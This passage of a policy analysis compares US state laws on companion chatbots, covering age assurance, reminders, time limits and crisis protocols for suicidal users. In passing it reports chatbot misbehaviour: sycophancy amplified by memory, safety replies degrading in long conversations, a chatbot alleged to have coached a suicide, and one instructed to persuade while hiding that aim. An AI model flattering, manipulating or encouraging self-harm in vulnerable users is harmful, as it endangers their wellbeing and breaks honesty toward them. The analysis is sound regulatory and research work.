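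The table shows how four products would probably fare. The last column is for a hypothetical law that covers only chatbots marketed for companionship, which is the simplest form of a purpose test.

| Product | California | Colorado, under the draft rules | Marketing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably covered | Covered if offered to consumers | Not covered |
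| Customer service bot | Exempt if used only for that | Exempt if it keeps to narrow tasks, such as billing questions | Not covered |
| Game character | Exempt if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex | Exempt if its dialogue keeps to the game | Not covered |

General-purpose assistants are the most important products to cover. A test based on how a chatbot is marketed would miss cases like Adam Raine's, and an operator could avoid it by rewriting an advertisement. California's test fits the evidence better because whether a chatbot becomes a confidant depends more on its users than on its marketing. However, the test leaves it unclear whether some products are covered, such as a friendly homework tutor that stores information about its pupils.

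Some of the narrower exemptions may also discourage companies from letting their chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis line. FPF asked Colorado in July to clarify its exemption for services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic" (FPF's *Colorado ADM Chatbot Comment Letter* (2026)). The August draft gives examples such as tracking a purchase or scheduling an appointment, and includes menu-based and rule-based bots as long as they cannot hold a conversation about suicide. Under a literal reading, a shop's bot that answers a suicidal customer with a few kind words and a hotline number might lose the exemption, while one that replies "I didn't understand that" would keep it. California's exemption for game characters has the same problem. Regulators could solve it by stating that a referral to a crisis line doesn't count as discussing self-harm.

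### Google and the state carve-outs

Large technology companies have tried to influence these definitions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed from it in similar ways. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by injured users and limited when the children's rules applied. Arizona's rules, for example, protected only an "account holder who is a minor", so they would not have covered a child using a free chatbot without an account.

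Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. The company didn't respond to Transformer's questions about its role or the carve-outs. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said the bills followed a familiar lobbying method, in which companies supply the text and proxy groups make it look as if the bills have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". In September 2026, NPR published its own investigation of Google's part in drafting such bills.

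The similar wording, Google's support and the hearing in Hawaii are good evidence that Google influenced the bills, but they don't establish who wrote them. Not all of the bills' provisions became law. Five of the six states had passed companion chatbot laws by September, and Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's is the only one of the twelve state laws with no exceptions for business or other narrow uses. Colorado's law requires operators to estimate users' ages, which is much stricter than Arizona's proposal.

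### What an operator must know about age

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a narrower standard than the usual "knows, or has reason to know". In its *Comments on CA SB 976 Rulemaking* (2026), about California's social media law, CCIA argues that regulators should require actual knowledge because age verification raises constitutional problems. An actual-knowledge standard protects privacy, but it also gives operators a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

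Colorado and Georgia therefore require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating users' ages. Georgia's duty depends only on how likely children are to reach features that may generate sexually explicit content, so it may do little about dependence or delusions.

Under Adam's Law, an operator can avoid determining ages by giving everyone most of the children's protections, including the time limits and the ban on targeted advertising. But it can't relax the default settings for an adult until it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child, so adults who want memory or longer sessions may still have to prove their age.

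### How the device signal works

Operators that choose to determine age must begin with a signal from the user's device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 created this system, and AB 1856 revised it in September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the text, which works as follows:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The person answering should be an adult or, for a child's device, a parent or guardian.
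2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app's developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The operating system or store sends the bracket, with no more information than the law requires.
5. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This knowledge extends to the developer's website when the user has an account there.
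6. The developer must rely on the signal unless it has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong, such as a different age that a parent entered in a family account. It must then use that information instead.

The system starts on January 1, 2027. Operating system providers have until July 1 to ask about devices that people set up before the start date, and developers have until then to request signals for many apps already installed.

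The signal resembles the "child flag" that Ambrose favours, except that every account holder must answer the question. It reveals little about anyone, but nobody checks the answer, so a teenager who sets up a phone alone can claim to be 40. A child who borrows a parent's tablet will also look like an adult, and the law does not hold companies liable for this or for honest errors in the signal. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that Utah and Texas passed laws requiring app stores to verify ages. Google and Meta supported California's lighter approach, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*.

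### The fallback for web browsers

The age signal comes through apps, but many people open chatbots in a browser. Legislators considered extending the system to browsers and websites but dropped the idea in 2026, which the digital rights group EFF (2026) welcomed. When the signal can't establish a user's age, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, a test Adam's Law takes from SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media.

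The attorney general proposed rules for that test in May 2026 and must adopt final ones by January 1, 2027, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Eichen and Leong report that the proposal would allow facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It would reject self-declared age. FPF's *California SB 976 Comment Letter* (2026) summarises the standard for these methods, which would have to be "reasonably effective", consistent and testable. According to the California Department of Justice, operators would also have to allow appeals, prevent fraud, and treat any user they had identified as a minor as one at every point of access.

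California's age-check rules are oddly stricter for browsers than for apps. In an app, the operator may accept an unverified age that someone typed into a phone. In a browser, a typed age is not enough, and an adult without a linked account may have to submit a face scan. The browser rule is better at keeping children out of the adult version but worse for privacy. California seems to have ended up with both rules because the signal scheme no longer covers browsers.

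### Colorado's draft rules on age

Colorado's draft would require operators to use device signals to judge a user's age, but they couldn't ignore reliable evidence that contradicted those signals. They couldn't rely solely on self-declared age or make government identification the only option. They would have to test their methods and show accuracy "in line with industry standard rates", although the draft gives no figure. If the result was inconclusive, they couldn't treat the user as an adult.

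The draft also lists ways an operator might wilfully disregard a child's age, such as ignoring parents' complaints, overlooking repeated talk about high school, or using a form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date.

These requirements would limit operators to collecting the data they need for age assurance, but would also make them reassess a user's age using conversations, behaviour and payment methods. For a chatbot, this could mean searching someone's most private messages for signs of adolescence. The operator already has those messages, so it would collect little new data, but it would be using them for a purpose the user may not expect.

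The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) schedules a hearing on the draft for October 26, 2026, and the draft would take effect on January 1, 2027. Eichen and Leong think largely the same estimation methods would satisfy both Colorado and California, which would make compliance cheaper.

### Age prediction in practice

OpenAI was estimating users' ages before either state's requirements took effect. It announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026) that it would predict whether accounts on ChatGPT's consumer plans probably belonged to someone under 18. The model bases its prediction on when people use the service, the account's age and the age the user gave at signup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT restricts material such as sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm for accounts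 it classifies as belonging to minors.

Age predictions can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months may get the teenage version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the user then receives an email and can restore the adult version by verifying their age through Persona, an outside service. The Decoder reports that this can involve a selfie. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

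OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its age predictor is wrong, so outsiders can't tell how many children it misses or how many adults it wrongly restricts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI have barred minors from their chatbots. To enforce a ban like this, a company still has to identify which users are minors.

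An invented example shows why error rates matter. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them children, and an age estimator identifies 95% of the children but wrongly flags 10% of the adults as children. It misses 5 children and restricts 90 adults. The table compares this with some alternatives, also using invented figures.

| Approach | Children missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator alone | 5 | 90 |
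| Estimator, after 80 of the flagged adults prove their age | 5 | 10 |
| Self-declared age, if half of the children lie | 50 | 0 |
| Children's protections for everyone | 0 | 900 |

The estimator flags 185 people, and almost half of them are adults. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were children, it would flag 19 children and 98 adults, or about five adults for every child. A company that announces "95% accuracy" therefore tells the public very little. Regulators need separate error rates for children and adults, and an estimate of how many users are children.

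The acceptable number of mistaken flags depends on what happens to the people flagged. Wrongly flagging 90 adults may be acceptable to protect 95 children if those adults lose flattery and get break reminders. The mistakes are much more harmful if the operator excludes minors entirely, because the 90 adults lose the service until they can prove their age. Adam's Law makes exclusion an easy way to comply, so it may increase the harm from the errors that its age requirement makes inevitable.

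### Privacy against protection

EFF opposes all mandatory age verification, arguing that companies can leak or misuse the data they collect and that people should be able to use the internet without proving their age. It considers the Digital Age Assurance Act unconstitutional. Although the Act doesn't require verification, EFF expects the threat of penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child to push operating system makers into checking users' identity documents or faces. The revised Act's protection for companies that act in good faith should reduce that pressure.

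Other privacy advocates accept age checks under strict conditions. EPIC supports California's proposed rules for browsers. EPIC's earlier *SB 976 Hearing Comment* (2025) urged the state to put privacy ahead of accuracy, favour cryptographic methods, and require a check only when a user tries to access a regulated feature.

The reply to EFF is that self-declared age gives the least protection to children determined to get the adult version, who only have to enter a different birth year. That is a good reason to look beyond self-declaration, but not to demand identification from everyone. Checking the device signal first, then estimating age from limited account information, and asking for proof only from people who dispute the result would expose far fewer adults, though it would still miss some children. Privacy deserves more weight for chatbots than for many other products because users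 may be less willing to write about suicide or abuse if they fear that an operator could link their identity to their messages.

### Adults left outside

Adults can be vulnerable too, and rules that apply only to minors don't cover people aged 18 to 21, who are in the peak years for the onset of psychosis. The Colorado Sun reports that the mother of a Colorado man who killed himself alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as a "frighteningly effective suicide coach". Colorado's draft rules at least define separate age categories for users aged 18 to 24 and for older adults, which could help regulators see whether young adults have particular problems.

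California's companion chatbot laws give adults little beyond SB 243's disclosure and crisis protocol. They do not require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering adults excessively, encouraging dependence or discouraging them from seeing a doctor. Most other states also concentrate on minors, although separate state laws cover products that offer therapy. ChatGPT's extra safety settings become optional when a user turns 18, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

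There are good reasons to treat adults differently from minors. A two-hour daily limit would insult most of them, and an adult may knowingly choose romantic role-play or a chatbot that stores details of a long illness. Some of the people who could benefit most from such products are isolated or disabled.

Legislators could try to protect only vulnerable adults, but operators would then have to detect mental illness. That is more intrusive than estimating age and probably less accurate, because screening for rare conditions produces many false alarms. It would be simpler to extend to adults only the children's rules that would take little away from them. Few adults benefit from a chatbot that encourages self-harm or discourages them from seeking medical help, so the duty to take reasonable measures against those replies could apply to everyone, without an age check. Time limits, memory settings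 and bans on romance could still apply only to children.

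## Disclosures, reminders and time limits

The simplest safeguards in these laws leave the model itself alone. An operator can add a label, a timer or a default setting without retraining anything, and a regulator can quickly check whether it is there. Each safeguard has its own purpose:

- A notice at the start that the user is talking to a machine prevents outright deception.
- Repeating the notice during a long session is supposed to stop a user who knew this at the start from coming to treat the chatbot as a person.
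- A suggestion to take a break gives the user an easy point at which to stop.
- A time limit ends the session whether or not the user wants to stop, which leaves time for sleep and other people.
- Turning off notifications stops the app from drawing the user back.
- Turning off persistent conversational memory keeps one day's suspicion or despair out of the next day's replies.

### How often users get reminders

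MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the intervals that states had chosen by June 2026.

| State | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No fixed interval | Every three hours |

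New York's rule took effect on November 5, 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, *Ask the expert*, 2026).

California's entry in the table is about to change. Adam's Law replaces the three-hour rule with a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained that the two rules would overlap. The final law removes the overlap but does not define "periodically".

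A 15-year-old who talks to her chatbot for three hours every night would get New York's reminder just as she was about to stop, but she would get Washington's twice before then. A teenager who opens the app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time might never see a repeated reminder in either state, depending on how a continuing session is defined. This gap could be serious, because *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that those who felt dependent on AI differed from the others in how often they used chatbots, but not in how long their sessions lasted.

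### California's default settings

By default, Adam's Law limits children to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and turns off notifications and memory. A parent can change these settings only by linking an account to the child's. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots combined, but each operator has a separate limit, so a child who runs out of time on one company's chatbots can move to another's.

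Under the memory rule for users aged 16 and 17, an operator may store old conversations for the teenager to reopen, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile. It may leave memory on by default only if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its other safety measures. For example, it could prevent the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on subjects it has identified as high-risk, or limit the length of conversations.

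This rule has decent technical support. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using invented conversations in which users held mistaken beliefs about science, medicine or morals. Memory increased sycophancy in every condition, by up to 40% over models that were given the earlier conversation itself. This seemed to happen mainly because the memory systems saved snippets of what the user had said and dropped the context that corrected it. Three modest changes to a memory system removed much of the problem without making the system worse at recalling facts. It is therefore reasonable to let operators keep memory if they can show that their controls work. But the tests dealt with ordinary misconceptions, and controls may work less well for delusions.

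### Whether less time helps

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that at first appears to support time limits. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

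The differences between the randomised groups were small. With daily use held constant, people who used the neutral and engaging voices ended the month less lonely than those who typed, by 0.04 and 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 and 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could choose any topic. These comparisons are not purely experimental, because they adjust for daily use, and people in the voice groups chose to talk for longer.

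People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had started. These findings are only correlations, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, and a person whose month is going badly may well talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, so the trial cannot show whether a limit of one or two hours would help.

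Other studies come closer to testing the effects of cutting down. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day either to abstain from AI assistants or to carry on as usual. Abstaining made people less lonely and led them to socialize more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that heavier use went with lower well-being, apparently because heavy users spent less time with others in person, though this is also a correlation.

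By contrast, a smaller trial appears to have found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports the result in its summary of what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants.

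The abstention experiment is the best reason to think that using chatbots less would help some people. However, it tested giving up chatbots rather than using them less, and none of these studies supports the figures of one hour and two hours.

Time may also be the wrong thing to limit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user. People who talked to the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and they relied on the model slightly more. An hourly limit would not have interrupted any of these conversations. If a chatbot's manner can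 create attachment in ten minutes a day, a time limit cannot replace rules about how it behaves.

In the same trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the model could see a user's earlier chats. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, so the main argument for turning memory off is concern about sycophancy.

### Whether reminders work

Legislators who require reminders assume that people become less attached to a chatbot when they remember that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to several studies in which people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew that the chatbots were not human. Some people confide in a chatbot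 because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminders could make people more attached.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could do harm. A lonely person who hears that their one source of support is not a person may feel lonelier. They warn that, in the most extreme case, a user might start to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message. They want research on when to send or withhold reminders and how to word them, but do not want to abolish them.

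This argument relies on related research, and nobody appears to have tested reminders on people who are already attached to a companion. In the nearest experiment, which concerned politics, 1,500 British adults talked briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Some saw no label, while others saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, modelled on the notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required since August 2, 2026. The label made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their minds or how warmly they felt towards the chatbot, although 98% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been talking to an AI.

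A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that aim. This cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to about 6, and people rated the chatbot as colder. A companion app might similarly tell users that it makes money when they come back every day. It is unclear whether that would reduce attachment, and any effect might fade as users got used to the notice.

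Labels do have some effect on how people receive comfort. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, every reply came from an AI, but participants rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as written by a human. This suggests disclosure matters most when users would otherwise think they were talking to a person, which is a good reason to keep the notice at the start. The evidence for repeating it every hour is much weaker. New York's line about human emotion seems the most likely to hurt an isolated user, and a plain suggestion to take a break avoids that risk.

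### The 17-year-old's school work

TechNet objects to fixed limits mainly because they suit some products and not others. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the same limits would apply to a companion app and to a general-purpose assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. It also argued that fixed limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, which is supposed to fit the safeguards to the product.

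These settings are only defaults, though, so a parent can raise the time limit before exams or turn on memory for a long project. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that strict privacy defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new control.

This works for families where a parent links an account. If no parent does, the settings stay locked, and a 17-year-old with an essay due must stop after two hours or switch to another company's chatbot. Operators must promote their parental controls, which should help a little. But the parents least likely to respond may be those whose children most need an adult to notice how they use the chatbot.

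School work may also carry risks. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the link between time spent and emotional dependence was stronger among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. This is another correlation, and the participants were adults, but it is a reason not to exempt homework automatically.

TechNet still has a good case against time limits for older teenagers. California already has a separate memory rule for users aged 16 and 17, and it could similarly let them extend their own sessions. TechNet's objection to notification limits is weaker. It opposed even the June draft, which would have blocked notifications only overnight and during school hours. The final law turns them off at all hours by default, but a student loses very little as a result.

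### What a regulator should measure

A regulator should first check that the safeguards reach users, because counting the reminders that operators send would show only that operators comply. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether current AI systems disclose that they are AI, and found that disclosure failed in common uses, varied between providers and was easy to suppress with instructions. Inspectors should therefore test voice as well as text, and role-play as well as plain questions. They also need to know how many minors' accounts have a linked parent, and which defaults those parents change.

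The next step is to measure what users do. Operators' logs can show whether people stop within a few minutes of a reminder, how soon they come back and whether they chat less at night. But one company's logs can't show that a child has moved to a competitor or opened an adult account. A regulator would have to survey teenagers about their total chatbot use to find that out.

Well-being is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. Operators could randomly vary the wording and timing of reminders, then ask users about loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people. They should report results for isolated users separately, because a reminder that has no effect on most people could still distress this smaller group, and an average would hide that. California would also need baseline figures from before its defaults begin in July 2027.

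Laws that take effect in Washington and neighbouring Oregon on January 1, 2027 will allow a rough test of whether more frequent reminders work better. Washington requires reminders for minors every hour, while Oregon requires them every three hours. If teenagers' use changes in the same way in both states, the shorter interval probably achieves little. The comparison will work only if operators don't send hourly reminders in both states.

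## Detecting and answering a user in crisis

Unlike labels and timers, which apply to every user, a crisis protocol applies when a user writes something that suggests they may hurt themselves. The operator then has to notice the message, judge how serious it is, change the chatbot's reply, point the user to help and sometimes tell someone else. Each step depends on the one before it, so if the detector misses a message, the user may not be referred to help.

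### What the law requires

Article 47, New York's 2025 companion law, requires an operator to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when it identifies a risk, according to Orrick. The protocol that California's SB 243 requires focuses on the chatbot's output. It must aim to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and include a notice that refers users to a hotline or text line if they express such thoughts. Both laws protect adults as well as children. But SB 243's crisis duty sets no standard of accuracy, so an operator with a well-written protocol may comply even if its detector is poor.

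Adam's Law adds more detailed duties for children from July 1, 2027:

- The operator must provide timely support within the service and a clear referral to a crisis line.
- Once it determines that a child's risk of suicide or self-harm is a "credible and imminent threat", it has to choose between alerting a parent with a connected account and giving the child a streamlined way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.
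- If it chooses to notify the parent, it must do so as soon as practicable and tell the child. It may not count on this option where the notice would risk serious harm to the child.
- It must warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger.
- After it notifies a parent, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. It may not delete the account during that time.

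Before the bill passed, legislators weakened its duty to alert parents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the June draft, which would have required operators to notify linked parents within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including severe psychological harm. The final law requires notice in fewer situations, sets no fixed deadline, and lets the operator offer a helpline connection instead.

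Letting operators choose between notifying a parent and offering a helpline connection is sensible, because many children have no linked parent and some have a dangerous one. But it also gives operators a reason to avoid notifying parents, because sending a notice triggers the duty to preserve records and offering a helpline connection does not. An operator that always offers the connection instead has to preserve conversations only if it learns of a death or serious self-harm, and it may never find out. The law would work better if the duty to keep records began when the operator determined that a child was in danger.

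### Detecting the signs

Companies train the chatbot itself to recognise distress, and many also run a classifier, a separate model that scans conversations for particular content. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier on Claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may also trigger it. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break its rules. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that these had failed to block some replies, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

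Indirect wording is harder to catch. A question that sounds ordinary by itself may be alarming if the user spent the previous hour describing despair, or did so in a different chat last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced that the company had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, and that a separate model had begun to write "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry those signs into later chats. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

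In OpenAI's tests, safe responses rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when signs of risk were spread over several chats. The 39% figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would still be poor, or from 60% to 90%.

Adam's Law turns off persistent conversational memory for children by default, but its definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", which leaves room for detection across chats. This exclusion is probably right, but it means an operator may keep notes on a child's suicidal thoughts even when the memory setting is off.

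Users can also take back what they said. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers on August 18. A tester reported going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything and tell no one. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult. A good protocol would treat such a request as a reason for more concern.

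### Deciding how serious the signs are

Adam's Law does not define "credible" or "imminent", or specify how hard an operator must look for danger. A child with a suicide plan for tonight would presumably meet the test, but one who has thought about dying for months might not. An operator that sets its threshold very high will rarely "determine" that anyone is in danger. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the company similarly assesses the "specificity and imminency" of the risk when a user report or an outside referral raises a concern.

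Any threshold will produce errors, and false alarms can outnumber correct flags when real cases are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 1,500 of them (0.15%, OpenAI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT) show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector's sensitivity is the share of these 1,500 people that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag.

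| Sensitivity and specificity | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 90% and 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 50% and 99.99% | 750 | 750 | about 100 | 88% |

The first detector is wrong about seven of every eight people it flags, even though it sounds excellent. That error rate is acceptable for automatic referrals, because someone who doesn't need a helpline number loses only a few seconds by seeing one. Operators should therefore set a low threshold for referrals, as long as the message doesn't stop the conversation or appear so often that people ignore it.

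The same detector would work badly for parental alerts, because most of them would frighten a family needlessly and some would expose a private conversation about something else. The third detector gets most of its alerts right, but it misses half of the people in danger. A company can't fix both problems by adjusting the threshold, because raising it to prevent false alarms also makes the detector miss more real cases.

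Human reviewers can help by checking flags before anyone outside the company is told. But ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so the first detector would produce about 11 million flags a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 47,000 full-time workers. Even if the company reviewed flags only for the 1% of users who had, say, linked a parent or named a contact, it would need about 470 reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so its automated system must be sending them a much narrower set of cases. Review also means that a stranger reads some of a user's most private messages.

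### Changing the reply

Once the system detects a crisis, the chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, acknowledge the person's distress and find out whether they are safe. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively.

In October 2025, OpenAI published test results for an updated GPT-5. An automated grader judged that the model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed, so some experts would be unhappy with some replies even if a model scored perfectly. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

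More recent results show that progress can reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the models the company introduced in ChatGPT on August 6, reports tests in which a simulated user talks to the chatbot at length and adapts to its answers. In the self-harm conversations, 96.7% of replies from the previous model, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of replies that violated the policies therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% for self-harm on a separate test of teen safety rules, which did not use conversations of this kind.

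OpenAI released the model anyway. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users, and that ChatGPT has further safeguards that the tests left out. It had also chosen the test conversations because they were difficult, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. But anyone relying on the October 2025 figures would have missed the setback. On September 3, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the new model responds more safely when danger emerges from the context, but gives no score for self-harm.

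Long conversations have been a known weakness since at least August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first but break its own rules many messages later. The company reported in October that GPT-5 remained over 95% reliable in long conversations. A month later, a report by Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab found that leading chatbots' performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. Operators could reduce the risk by having a separate system check late replies as strictly as early ones, since the chatbot's decline over a long conversation would not affect that system.

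A reply can also follow the rules and still fail to help the user. In its 2026 test, Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT 201 prompts that child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, nearly all replies contained a question, often about whether the user was safe, and 28% ended with one. After the launch, 13% contained a question and 2% ended with one. Without such questions, an operator will struggle to tell whether a threat is "imminent".

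### Referring the user to a helpline

As of August 2025, ChatGPT directed suicidal users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. Claude shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, users may also see a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for when suicidal thoughts return. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject, and that users could call or text 988 directly from Claude. This direct connection resembles the second option in Adam's Law.

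Less detail is available on the other large companies. In November 2025, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week that Meta trains its AIs to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers and to connect them with expert help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Character.AI added crisis resources after several lawsuits. Google introduced stricter content rules for teenagers using Gemini and lessons on responsible use for new accounts, but the committee lists no crisis referrals or alerts for Gemini.

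Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk. Single messages are the easiest case, and that model is now out of date.

ChatGPT's referrals were less consistent. The table shows the share of its replies in Common Sense Media's tests that named a hotline, counting only replies to prompts that warranted a crisis resource.

| Subject | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After |
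|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The decline looks less severe if other kinds of help are counted. The share of replies that offered a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource fell only from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The new teen settings may not be responsible for either change, because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's models during the months of testing. ChatGPT also targeted its referrals badly, offering a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one.

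A referral can also do harm if it ends the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Advising someone like her to see a therapist would miss the problem, because she already had a therapist and wasn't telling them about these thoughts. A chatbot that recites a crisis line number and refuses to continue may end the only conversation in which the person is being honest. A better response would give the number, keep talking safely, and help the user work out what to say to someone they know.

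It's unclear how often users act on referrals. The scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Sense Media measure what the chatbot writes, not how many people then call a helpline or whether the call helps. Operators that offer a call button could at least count how often people press it. They could also randomly show some users a number and offer to connect others, and ask helplines to record how callers found them. A direct connection probably works better than a number because it takes less effort, but legislators wrote it into Adam's Law without evidence that it does.

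### Alerting a parent or another person

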